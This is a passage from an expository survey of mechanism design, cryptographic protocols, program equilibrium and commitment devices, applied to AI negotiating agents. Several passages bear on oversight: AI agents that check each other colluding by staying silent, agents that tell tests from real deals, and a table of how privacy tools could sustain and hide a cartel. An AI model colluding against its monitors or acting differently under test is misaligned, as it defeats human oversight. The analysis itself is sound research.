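B's threat is believable because B collects 5 when A gives way. In other games, punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, who may not carry out the threat. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubacek, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) proved that for some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on such empty threats.

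Deposits can supply a penalty from outside the game. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo have both players deposit money in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract publicly recommends a move to each player. Afterwards, each player reports whether the other complied, and a player reported for not complying loses the deposit. By their formula, deposits of 2 each would let the two drivers both wait and collect 4. However, each driver could now demand money from the other by threatening to make a false report. Hubáček and Yeo show that their protocol is safe from such extortion in a single game if every recommendation pays both players equally, but they assume that the players know each other's identities and can go to court.

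### Why a rational party may withhold its share

*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) uses a pot of gold to illustrate another problem. Suppose someone has hidden the gold and left each of three heirs a share of the secret location, and they need all three shares to find it. Halpern and Teague assume that each heir wants above all to learn the secret, and then wants as few others as possible to learn it.

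The heirs are supposed to reveal their shares simultaneously, so no heir's choice can influence the others'. If the other two reveal theirs, an heir learns the location whether or not she reveals her own, and revealing it only helps her rivals. If they don't, revealing her share gains her nothing. All three therefore keep their shares secret, and no one finds the gold.

Spreading the exchange over many rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody will send anything useful in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague proved that under their assumptions no protocol with a known maximum length works, and pointed out that all the standard protocols for secure computation have such a maximum. They require more than a Nash equilibrium. If any two of the three shares were enough, everyone revealing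 would be a Nash equilibrium, since one heir's silence would change nothing. They reject this equilibrium because staying silent never leaves an heir worse off and sometimes makes her the only one to learn the secret.

The remedy is to hide which round will count. In a simplified version, a dealer issues fresh shares each round and every heir tosses a coin. Those with heads send their shares, and then everyone reveals their coin. If someone had heads but sent nothing, the others quit for good. An heir who cheats like this learns the secret alone only if both of the others also had heads, which has a probability of 1/4, and otherwise gets nothing. If the gold is worth £90,000 and is split equally among those who find it, cheating earns her £22,500 on average, less than the £30,000 she would get by being honest.

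The simplified version has a flaw. When exactly two coins land heads, the heir with tails receives both shares and learns the secret alone without cheating. In the full protocol, the heirs first find out whether the number of heads is odd, without learning each other's coins, and send shares only if it is. An heir with heads then knows that the other two coins are both heads or both tails. With fair coins these are equally likely, so cheating would bring £45,000 on average, more than honesty. The coins must therefore be biased towards tails. If heads comes up 40 per cent of the time, cheating brings about £27,700 and honesty is again the better choice. But the exchange succeeds only when all three coins land heads, which takes about 78 steps on average. A larger gain from cheating would require a lower chance of heads, and therefore more steps.

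The dealer must be honest and messages must arrive on time. Halpern and Teague believed the problem had no solution without these conditions, and claimed it also had none for two parties. In *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, Gordon and Katz (2006) refuted the two-party claim with a protocol and showed how to avoid using the dealer repeatedly.

In secure computation, agents with the heirs' preferences would also lie about their inputs, even to a perfect mediator. For example, if haulier C overstates its capacity by one tonne, the computed total is one tonne too high, and only C knows to correct it. Halpern and Teague's protocol for general computation therefore covers only functions for which telling a mediator the truth is already an equilibrium.

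### Coalitions and faulty agents

Agents may also collude, and some may be faulty or have aims that nobody anticipated. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) addresses both problems. It defines an equilibrium as (k,t)-robust if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate so that all its members gain, even with the help of t malicious agents, and if no t agents can make the others worse off by misbehaving.

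They proved that if a plan is (k,t)-robust with a mediator and there are more than 3k + 3t agents, the agents can produce exactly the same outcomes just by exchanging messages. Ten agents, for example, can tolerate a coalition of two and one faulty agent. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) worked out what smaller groups need and proved that the thresholds cannot be lowered in general.

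| n must be greater than | What the agents need besides private channels | Smallest group for k = 1, t = 1 | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3k + 3t | Nothing | 7 | 10 |
| 2k + 3t | Known utilities, and a punishment that leaves everyone worse off | 6 | 8 |
| 2k + 2t | Reliable broadcast; cheating may still gain a tiny amount | 5 | 7 |
| k + 3t | Cryptography; cheating may still gain a tiny amount | 5 | 6 |
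| k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys; cheating may still gain a tiny amount | 3 | 4 |

With more than 3k + 3t agents, the designer does not need to know what the agents want. More than two-thirds of them follow the protocol, which is enough to correct false messages and finish without the others, so agents that deviate cannot change the result, whatever their motives. Abraham and colleagues note that the 1988 protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson already achieves this. That protocol's limit on malicious agents therefore applies to self-interested ones too, so three hauliers are again too few.

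The theorem also assumes that messages arrive on schedule. For networks without that guarantee, one theorem in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires n to be greater than 3k + 4t. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that agents must trust the private channels instead of the mediator and, in small groups, must also trust the directory of keys.

The number n includes only the agents in the game. The theorem applies equally to a robust plan to keep lorries in the yard, because robustness protects the members of a group from one another but does not protect their customers.

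### The auctioneer's temptation

In most markets, a seller or platform with its own interests is in charge. Suppose two agents submit sealed bids of 10 and 6 in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rule made the drivers truthful. The seller should charge 6, but it can invent a bid of 9 and charge 9. The winner cannot tell, because a real rival might have bid 9. Bidders who expect this will bid less than the item is worth to them, so the auction is no longer truthful.

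Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller does best by running it honestly, even when the seller could cheat without being detected. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, restate Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, that a seller who wants the highest possible revenue from one item cannot run an auction that is truthful, credible and limited to one round. A sealed second-price auction is truthful and takes one round, but it is not credible. A sealed first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is credible and takes one round, but bidders understate their values. An ascending auction is truthful and credible, because a seller who adds fake bids may push the price past the last real bidder and lose the sale. But the number of rounds can't be known in advance, which rules it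 out for online advertising, where an auction has to finish before the page loads. Major advertising exchanges have switched to first-price auctions under pressure for transparency.

Cryptographic commitments stop the seller from inventing a bid after seeing the real ones, but the seller can still commit to fake bids in advance and open only the useful ones. In this scheme, every bidder commits to a bid, the seller passes all the commitments on to all the bidders, and no one opens a bid until every bidder has all the commitments. Suppose a lone buyer values an item at either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2, then opens it and charges 2 if the buyer bid 2, or leaves it sealed and charges 1 if the buyer bid 1. The dishonest seller earns 1.5 on average.

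In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, anyone who fails to open a commitment pays a fine to the winner. Suppose the fine is 1 and the seller faces a bid of 1. The seller can open its fake bid and lose the sale, or leave it sealed, collect 1 from the winner and pay 1 back as the fine. Either way it earns nothing, so its average falls back to 1 and it doesn't gain by cheating. The auction is truthful and takes two rounds.

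The necessary fine depends on how common very high valuations are. If valuations have a known ceiling, a fine just above it is always enough. Without a ceiling, a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough if high valuations become rare at least as quickly as in an exponential distribution. If they are somewhat more common, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders, and a small gain from cheating may remain. If the chance that a buyer would pay more than x is 1/x, no fine works, because the seller can place enormous fake bids that rarely incur a fine and occasionally produce an enormous price. In practice, bidders would have to deposit the fine beforehand, because it can't be collected from a fake bidder afterwards.

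One strength of this design is that it doesn't rely on an honest majority. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that a seller can create thousands of fake bidders, and the thresholds in the table above mean little if one party can join under many names.

### Keeping the rules secret

Publishing a mechanism's rules can reveal private information. Suppose customers value a part at anything from £0 to £100, with every value equally likely. The supplier's most profitable price is then halfway between its cost and £100, so any customer who sees a posted price of £70 can work out that the part costs £40 to make.

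A mediator could keep the price secret, as the poet Goethe hoped in a story retold in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023). Goethe gave his lawyer his minimum price for a poem and invited his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

Their own solution, first presented as "Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms", has no lawyer. The seller commits cryptographically to all the rules and proves in zero knowledge that they are incentive compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. Each buyer then reports what they would pay, and the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules. Canetti and colleagues show that this works for any mechanism and any number of participants, given standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Their test of secrecy compares two runs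 with different hidden rules but the same reports and outcome. Nobody with realistic computing power can match the rules to the runs noticeably better than by guessing.

The outcome still leaks information. A customer who reports £60 and is refused learns that the price is above £60, and so the cost is above £20. One who reports £90 buys at £70 and learns the cost exactly. The protocol protects only the seller's secrets, because buyers send the seller their valuations openly. Hidden rules can also be incentive compatible and still charge some customers more than others. The method works for any property of the rules, so a competition authority could require a proof that they treat everyone alike, but it would have to think of the property in advance.

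### Large groups

In a large enough group, a mediator can limit each report's effect on the other agents so much that an agent gains little by lying. For example, a navigation app might ask drivers for their destinations and suggest routes. One car barely affects anyone else's journey, but one driver's report can still change which traffic plan the app chooses.

*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with people who each choose between the beach and the mountains and enjoy either place more in company. A mediator sends everyone to whichever place the minority prefers. Most people therefore go to the place they like less, but nobody gains by going to the other place alone. When mountain lovers are barely in the majority, one of them can switch the destination to the mountains by refusing to be counted, which doubles their own payoff from 5 to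 10.

The solution is a variant of differential privacy that the same researchers call joint differential privacy. A driver's report can freely affect their own suggested route, which has to start where they are. But changing the report can multiply the probability of any set of suggestions to the other drivers by at most e^ε and add at most a tiny δ. The app achieves this by adding noise to its counts of cars on each road. Lying therefore has little effect on the other drivers' suggested routes, and the driver's own suggested route is already close to the best response to them. The most a driver can gain by lying or ignoring the advice is η + U(ε + δ + β), where η is how far the suggested routes are from an exact equilibrium, U is the largest possible payoff and β is the probability that the calculation fails.

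The noise also makes the suggested routes worse. With the best amount of noise, the temptation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of participants, so halving it takes sixteen times as many people. The 2012 result applies to any game in which each player has little effect on the others, but it assumes that players can opt out and cannot lie. With n players and k possible actions, the temptation is roughly k^(3/4)/n^(1/4). *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) allows players to lie and proves that truthful reporting is nearly optimal in congestion games such as traffic, where travel time depends on how many people choose the same road.

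For m roads and n drivers, the bound is m^(3/4) × √(log n)/n^(1/4), leaving out a constant and some smaller factors. With ten roads and a million drivers, it is about 0.66, where 1 is the worst possible delay on a single road. With a billion drivers, it is still 0.14. The bound covers the worst case, so a driver's actual temptation may be far smaller, but it gives no useful guarantee for three hauliers. The mediator also still sees every report, and removing the mediator would require secure computation as well.

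### What carries over to language-model agents

Most of these theorems describe agents by their utilities, but a language model has no explicit utilities. Its behaviour depends on its training and on instructions such as "get a good price but keep the supplier happy". A designer can estimate how much the principal values an outcome, but the agent may not act faithfully on the principal's preferences.

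The theorem for groups larger than 3k + 3t is least affected, because it doesn't depend on the deviators' utilities. With ten agents, it holds as long as at most three misbehave, whatever their reasons. But that limit is hard to justify when several of the agents may be copies of one model.

The traffic light with private signals is much more fragile. A driver who sees red is exactly indifferent between waiting and going, so an agent that valued going first at 5.2 instead of 5 would disobey. A designer can make obeying the better choice by having both drivers wait only a fifth of the time. Waiting on red is then worth 2 and going about 1.7, while the average payoff falls only from 3.33 to 3.2. That seems a worthwhile tradeoff for agents with uncertain goals.

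When an agent acts as the seller in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, its principal pays any fine, so the fine deters the agent only as far as the agent cares about its principal's money.

Rational secret sharing assumes that each heir wants to keep the secret from the others. The hauliers have less reason to withhold their shares, since none can carry the load alone and all need to know whether it fits. An agent trained to be helpful might also reveal its share when the theory predicts that it will stay silent. That would help the hauliers, but it would be a weakness in a negotiation.

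Halpern and colleagues point out that even a perfectly selfish program may have no best strategy, because it could always do slightly better by spending a little longer trying to break the encryption. They therefore accept a strategy as an equilibrium if no feasible alternative gains more than a negligible amount. They also prove that one can analyse the incentives in a simple game with ideal envelopes or mediators, and check separately that the cryptography represents that game faithfully. This suggests testing language models in the simple game, with a real mediator, to see whether they follow its advice. Good behaviour there would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the theorem guarantees only that equilibria carry over to the cryptographic version. A model that obeys a plain instruction to wait may still mishandle a protocol full of encrypted messages.

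## Models of conditional commitment and disclosure

Deposits are one way to hold an agent to a promise. Software agents could also show one another the programs that will make their decisions, so that each agent's decision can depend on the others' programs. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what rational parties could achieve this way and what they would have to reveal.

### Programs that read each other

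Suppose hauliers A and B each have a load that the other's lorry could bring home. Each gains 3 if the other carries its load and loses 1 by carrying the other's. They choose at the same time and will never deal with each other again. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get nothing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If A binds itself to cooperate, B still earns more by defecting. A therefore needs a commitment of the form "I will carry your load if you are bound to carry mine".

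In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. His example program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both hauliers submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot defects and B gets at most 0.

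*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) repeats an earlier objection that requiring identical programs is too fragile for practical use. One extra space in B's file would end the cooperation, and two developers working separately would never write the same program. A more robust program would base its decision on what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

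A could run B's program to see what it does, but if B's program also runs A's, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a program that avoids this problem. It cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, such as 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that choice. The chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and two copies always cooperate, because the last level cooperates and every level above copies it. If the other program always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector earns 0.15 on average instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating.

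### Cooperation by proof

Critch and colleagues study programs that use formal proofs to reason about each other. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", searches every proof up to a maximum length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Critch and colleagues show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to leave both waiting. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

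Let s stand for "the two copies cooperate". If a short enough proof of s exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, so s is true. This follows from the program's text, so the proof system can prove "if s has a proof, then s is true". Löb showed that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.

His argument uses a sentence T that refers to itself: "if T has a proof, then s is true". Suppose T has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that T has a proof. Combining this with T gives a proof of s, and if s has a proof, then s is true. So if T has a proof, s is true. That is T itself, so this reasoning is a proof of T. Since T has a proof, s has one too, and both copies will find it if their length limit allows.

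Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the result in the proof-checking language Lean. They also settled a question Critch and colleagues had left open about CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite choices when they meet. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. A developer who chose CupodBot, whose rule sounds more generous, would therefore do worse in both cases.

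These results concern what is possible in principle. Searching through every text of even a few hundred characters would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out the programs' choices by proof instead of running the searches. DupocBot treats an opponent as a defector if it can't analyse the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues see this as a benefit because it rewards agents that others can understand. But nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a large language model, so DupocBot would probably defect against one however cooperative it was.

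### What an agent gives away by showing its code

An agent that shows its program may also show its principal's secrets. A haulier's agent might contain the lowest rate it will accept and the point at which it gives in to threats. An agent does best if others believe that it never gives in, even if it would do so to avoid a disaster, but anyone who can read its code can tell that it would. Showing code also doesn't by itself prove that the agent is running that code. An attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) could confirm this.

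Ideally, B would learn only that A will cooperate. One proposed protocol uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets one party compute on another's encrypted data without reading it. A sends B its encrypted code, and B runs a test on it. The result, which is still encrypted, is a 1 or a 0 with B's digital signature. A decrypts the result, checks that it contains only one bit and a signature, and sends it back. A can't change the answer without invalidating the signature.

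However, the protocol limits only how much A reveals. B chooses what to test, and A can't see which test B ran. "Will this agent cooperate?" and "Will it accept less than £700?" both produce one bit. After ten tests like the second, B could pick out A's lowest rate from 1,024 possibilities.

It would be safer for A to commit cryptographically to its program and prove one agreed statement about it in zero knowledge. A computer can quickly check a formal proof that the program will cooperate, so A can show that it has such a proof without revealing the proof or the program. A also knows its own code and can take its time finding the proof, whereas DupocBot would have to search from scratch. A would still need a TEE or something similar to show that the committed program controls its actions. An overseer who watched the exchange would learn as little as B about what else the program does.

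### How much transparency cooperation needs

Most agents will have partial knowledge of each other. They may know which company's model the other agent uses, or how it behaved in earlier tests. Duclaux and colleagues describe this knowledge with a transparency map, a rule that turns an opponent's actual program into a belief about it, given as a probability for each program it might be. At one extreme, the map gives the true program a probability of 1, as in program equilibrium. At the other, every program produces the same belief, so agents learn nothing about each other and both defect, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

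Information about an opponent is useful only if it helps predict how the opponent will behave. For example, a record of good behaviour in tests is worth little if the agent can tell a test from a real deal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The theorem covers equilibria in which players don't choose their programs at random.

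They then calculated what happens among eight small programs, with the same payoffs as in the hauliers' table.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
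| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect |

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they choose their programs at random, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each averages 1.5. In the last, both always defect. To see which kind of equilibrium agents might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and in 955 of them the survivors were CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot.

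DupocBot survived in every population. A DefectBot earns a payoff of 3 from each CooperateBot, so it can spread once more than two-thirds of the population are CooperateBots. An OBot earns 3 from each TitForTatBot. Neither DefectBot nor OBot earns anything from DupocBot, so a minority of DupocBots can protect the others.

With partial transparency, each program cooperates if it is sure enough that its opponent is one it would want to cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits. They tried signals that make programs with similar behaviour look alike, and signals that make programs with similar code look alike. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an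 equilibrium.

| Certainty a program requires | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. When programs required 80 per cent certainty and the signals described behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

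The results at high transparency look fairly robust. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency calculation with seven, ten and twelve programs, at least 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation each time. The clean thresholds are less secure because they depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. If the main calculation assumes the wrong answer to that problem, cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns. These results are all for small hand-written programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect advanced language models to follow the same pattern but did not test any. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has begun to study such models in games of this type.

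Duclaux and colleagues consider more cooperation harmful in the case they study, where two AI agents are supposed to check each other's work. Each is tempted to report the other, and "cooperation" means that both stay silent. An overseer would then want to keep transparency below the threshold, while hauliers who want to carry each other's loads should aim above it. The model does not distinguish between these cases because its payoffs cover only the two players.

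### Disclosing only to agents that have committed themselves

Sometimes agents must share private information before they can agree, even though that information could be used against them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

In a hypothetical example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with a probability of 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the army is strong. Offering 0.6 would guarantee peace and leave country 1 with 0.4. Offering 0.2 would leave it with 0.8 if the army is weak, but lead to a war worth 0.2 to it if the army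 is strong, for an average of 0.68. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also find its one weak point. Suppose it would lose 0.3 from a sneak attack there. Country 1 wouldn't risk an attack without knowing the location, but would attack once it knew. A strong country 2 is then better off refusing the inspection and fighting.

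DiGiovanni and Clifton propose disclosing private information only to a party that has committed not to exploit it. Country 2 would open its bases only if country 1 had irrevocably given up the sneak attack and accepted a fair split. The two could then settle on 0.7 for country 2 and 0.3 for country 1, which gives each 0.1 more than war would.

The general version works for any number of parties. Each submits a device, such as a program, that examines the other devices and then decides what to disclose and how to act. If all the devices belong to an agreed set, they share their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one party submits a different device, the others share information only among themselves and punish that party. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others withheld their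 information from it and acted to minimize its payoff. These include efficient outcomes, in which no party could do better without another doing worse.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade. They assume that the parties can lie about what a deal is worth to them, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that every disclosure is verifiably true. In the earlier example, the customer would pay up to £1,000 for a delivery that costs the haulier £900. If both could prove their figures, their agents could commit to splitting the difference, disclose the figures and settle on £950. The haulier could prove much of its cost with signed invoices. The customer's limit is harder to prove because it exists only in the customer's mind and in its instructions to its agent, and the customer could have put a false limit in those instructions.

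The parties must also be able to inspect each other's devices, trust that the devices are binding and draw on a shared source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities, and present the theorem as an ideal to work towards. They also show that the parties need not use identical devices. Extending Oesterheld's idea, they describe a program that discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the others. A party that cheats this program can gain at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of it if ε is 1 per cent.

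To keep the programs private, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other completely but can report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to explain it, but a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. Economists call this kind of exploitation hold-up. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a sale in which two AI agents bargain inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

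Suppose an idea is worth v if the buyer invests in it, where v is between 0 and 1, and the inventor could earn a × v from it without the buyer. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the inventor disclosed and pay nothing. The inventor therefore discloses nothing and earns a × v, and the buyer gets 0.

Inside the TEE's sealed hardware, the inventor's agent explains the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price P. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything, including the buyer's agent's memory of the idea.

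The model assumes that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. The inventor gains P − av and the buyer gains v − P. These gains add up to v − av, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting P − av equal to v − P gives P = v(1 + a)/2, so the inventor's share of the value is (1 + a)/2.

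If an idea is worth 0.5 and a = 0.4, the inventor could earn 0.20 alone. The deal creates another 0.30, which the two sides split equally, so the price is 0.35 and each side gains 0.15.

A zero-knowledge proof could establish facts about the idea without a TEE, but the buyer would have to know which facts to ask for. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, a buyer receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol. The buyer expects a forklift but gets an elephant. An agent that could examine the whole idea would notice the difference. A proof can also reveal a fact that is valuable in itself. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes. A TEE doesn't entirely remove this problem, because an inventor who asks for a meeting about a new battery has already revealed that one may exist.

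### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

The companies that provide the TEEs might steal an idea if it is valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several providers so that any k of them could reconstruct it but fewer could not. Suppose k providers conspire, and each one's breach is detected independently with probability p. The probability that no breach is detected is (1 − p)^k, and each conspirator then gets v/k. If any breach is detected, every conspirator suffers a penalty C, such as the loss of its business.

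The conspiracy doesn't pay if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

(1 − p)^k × v/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C

Solving for v gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

v ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With k = 5 and p = 0.1, the probability of escaping detection is 0.59, and the limit is about 3.5C. A single provider with the same p could protect only 0.11C. (Stephenson and colleagues reach the same formula, but a line in their derivation gives the probability of detection as p^k, which is the probability of detecting all k breaches.) In the model, if an idea is worth more than the limit and the inventor can divide it, the inventor discloses only as much as the arrangement can protect.

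The formula assumes that conspirators who are caught get nothing from the theft. That seems optimistic, since they would still know the idea. If they could still profit from it in full, the limit would fall to kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k), or about 2C in the example. The formula also leaves out thieves who don't bear the penalty, such as outside hackers or a provider's dishonest employee. Stephenson and colleagues accept that attackers can breach real TEEs.

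They estimate that five cloud companies, any three of which could reconstruct the secret, might protect an idea worth about $1 billion. They set p at 0.5 per cent and C at $7.5 billion per company, assuming that a detected breach would destroy a company's entire TEE business. They also assume that large conspiracies are especially easy to detect. Without that assumption, the same figures give only about $340 million. Because the estimate is so sensitive to its assumptions, it shows at most that a TEE may be adequate for ordinary trade secrets but probably not for the most valuable ones.

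### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but misses by a random amount. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, so half of all deals fail. If it offers too much, the buyer loses money, but never more than the agent's budget allows, which is the right price for the best possible idea.

When a = 0.2 and ideas are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the buyer breaks even with errors of up to 0.4 in either direction without a budget, and up to 0.6 with one. When a = 0.4, as in the example above, the limits are 0.30 without a budget and 0.36 with one, so the budget helps much less. These are still large errors, because the average idea is worth only 0.5. The TEE never leaves the inventor worse off, because the inventor's agent can always refuse.

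An opponent that can talk the buyer's agent into overpaying would cause a different kind of error, one that always goes in the same direction. In the worst case, the agent would spend its whole budget every time. With a = 0.4, it would pay 0.70 for ideas worth 0.5 on average. The budget would limit the buyer's loss on each deal, but the buyer would be better off not using the agent.

### Threats, extortion and clashing commitments

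Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the hauliers' Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose A submits a program that defects 60 per cent of the time against an opponent that always cooperates, and always defects against any other opponent. B's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it 0.2 on average instead of nothing, while A earns 2.6. This is extortion, but it is also economically efficient, because no other outcome would make B better off without making A worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem therefore allows this outcome as well as equal cooperation.

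B could protect itself by committing first to reject unequal terms. Each side then has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it knows much about the other. The drivers at the narrow crossing are in the same position. A driver who could prove that they would go no matter what would get 5 and leave the other with 1, but they would crash if both did this.

Commitments can also clash in a sale inside a TEE. If a is again 0.4, the inventor's agent insists on 70 per cent of the idea's value. No inventor could earn more than 0.40 alone, so the buyer might give its agent a budget of only 0.40. This budget would raise the buyer's average gain from 0.15 to about 0.21 if inventors accepted any price that beat going alone. But if the idea is worth 0.9 and the inventor's agent cannot accept less than 0.63, there is no deal and the TEE deletes everything. The inventor then earns 0.36 alone and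 the buyer gets nothing, although both would have preferred a deal at 0.40. Stephenson and colleagues discuss this use of budgets and suggest that inventors could respond by disclosing less, or that the agents could inspect each other's budgets beforehand.

Conditional commitments may have no consistent outcome. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. If one will go if and only if the other goes, and the other will go if and only if the first stays at home, no combination of choices satisfies both. Their main model gives everyone the worst possible payoff when this happens. They show that with four or more players, any outcome can then be an equilibrium, including one that is bad for everybody, because a player who deviates alone causes a breakdown that leaves them no better off.

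Agents from different developers may run into such problems by accident. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained agents may not be able to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Even agents that can read them may disagree about what is fair. One might insist on splitting the gains from a deal equally, while another insists on splitting them in proportion to what each side invested. If neither can back down, they will lose a deal that two less committed negotiators would have made. A principal can reduce this risk by limiting its agent to commitments that expire quickly or that the other side has already accepted, but the agent will then be less able to resist an opponent that commits first.

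## The theory of collusion and of selective oversight

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or divide up customers. Suppose hauliers A, B and C agree to charge £1,000 for a delivery that would cost £700 under competition. Each can then win extra customers by secretly charging £950. To survive, the cartel needs agreed terms, a way to detect cheats, a punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating, and concealment from customers and the authorities. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a similar list for stable collusion: strong monitoring inside the group, credible punishment and weak monitoring from outside. Privacy tools could help with all four.

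| What the cartel needs | What the tools could supply |
|---|---|
| Agreement on terms | Secure computation can find the most profitable price or quotas from costs that members keep to themselves |
| Detection of cheating | Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a member's signed sales records match its quota |
| Punishment | A smart contract can hold deposits and confiscate those of cheats |
| Concealment | Encryption hides the talks, and interactive proofs leave no record that would convince a court |

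Even with the tools, a member could enter false costs to get a larger quota. Investigators can also see a smart contract on a public blockchain, so using one to punish members could expose the collusion.
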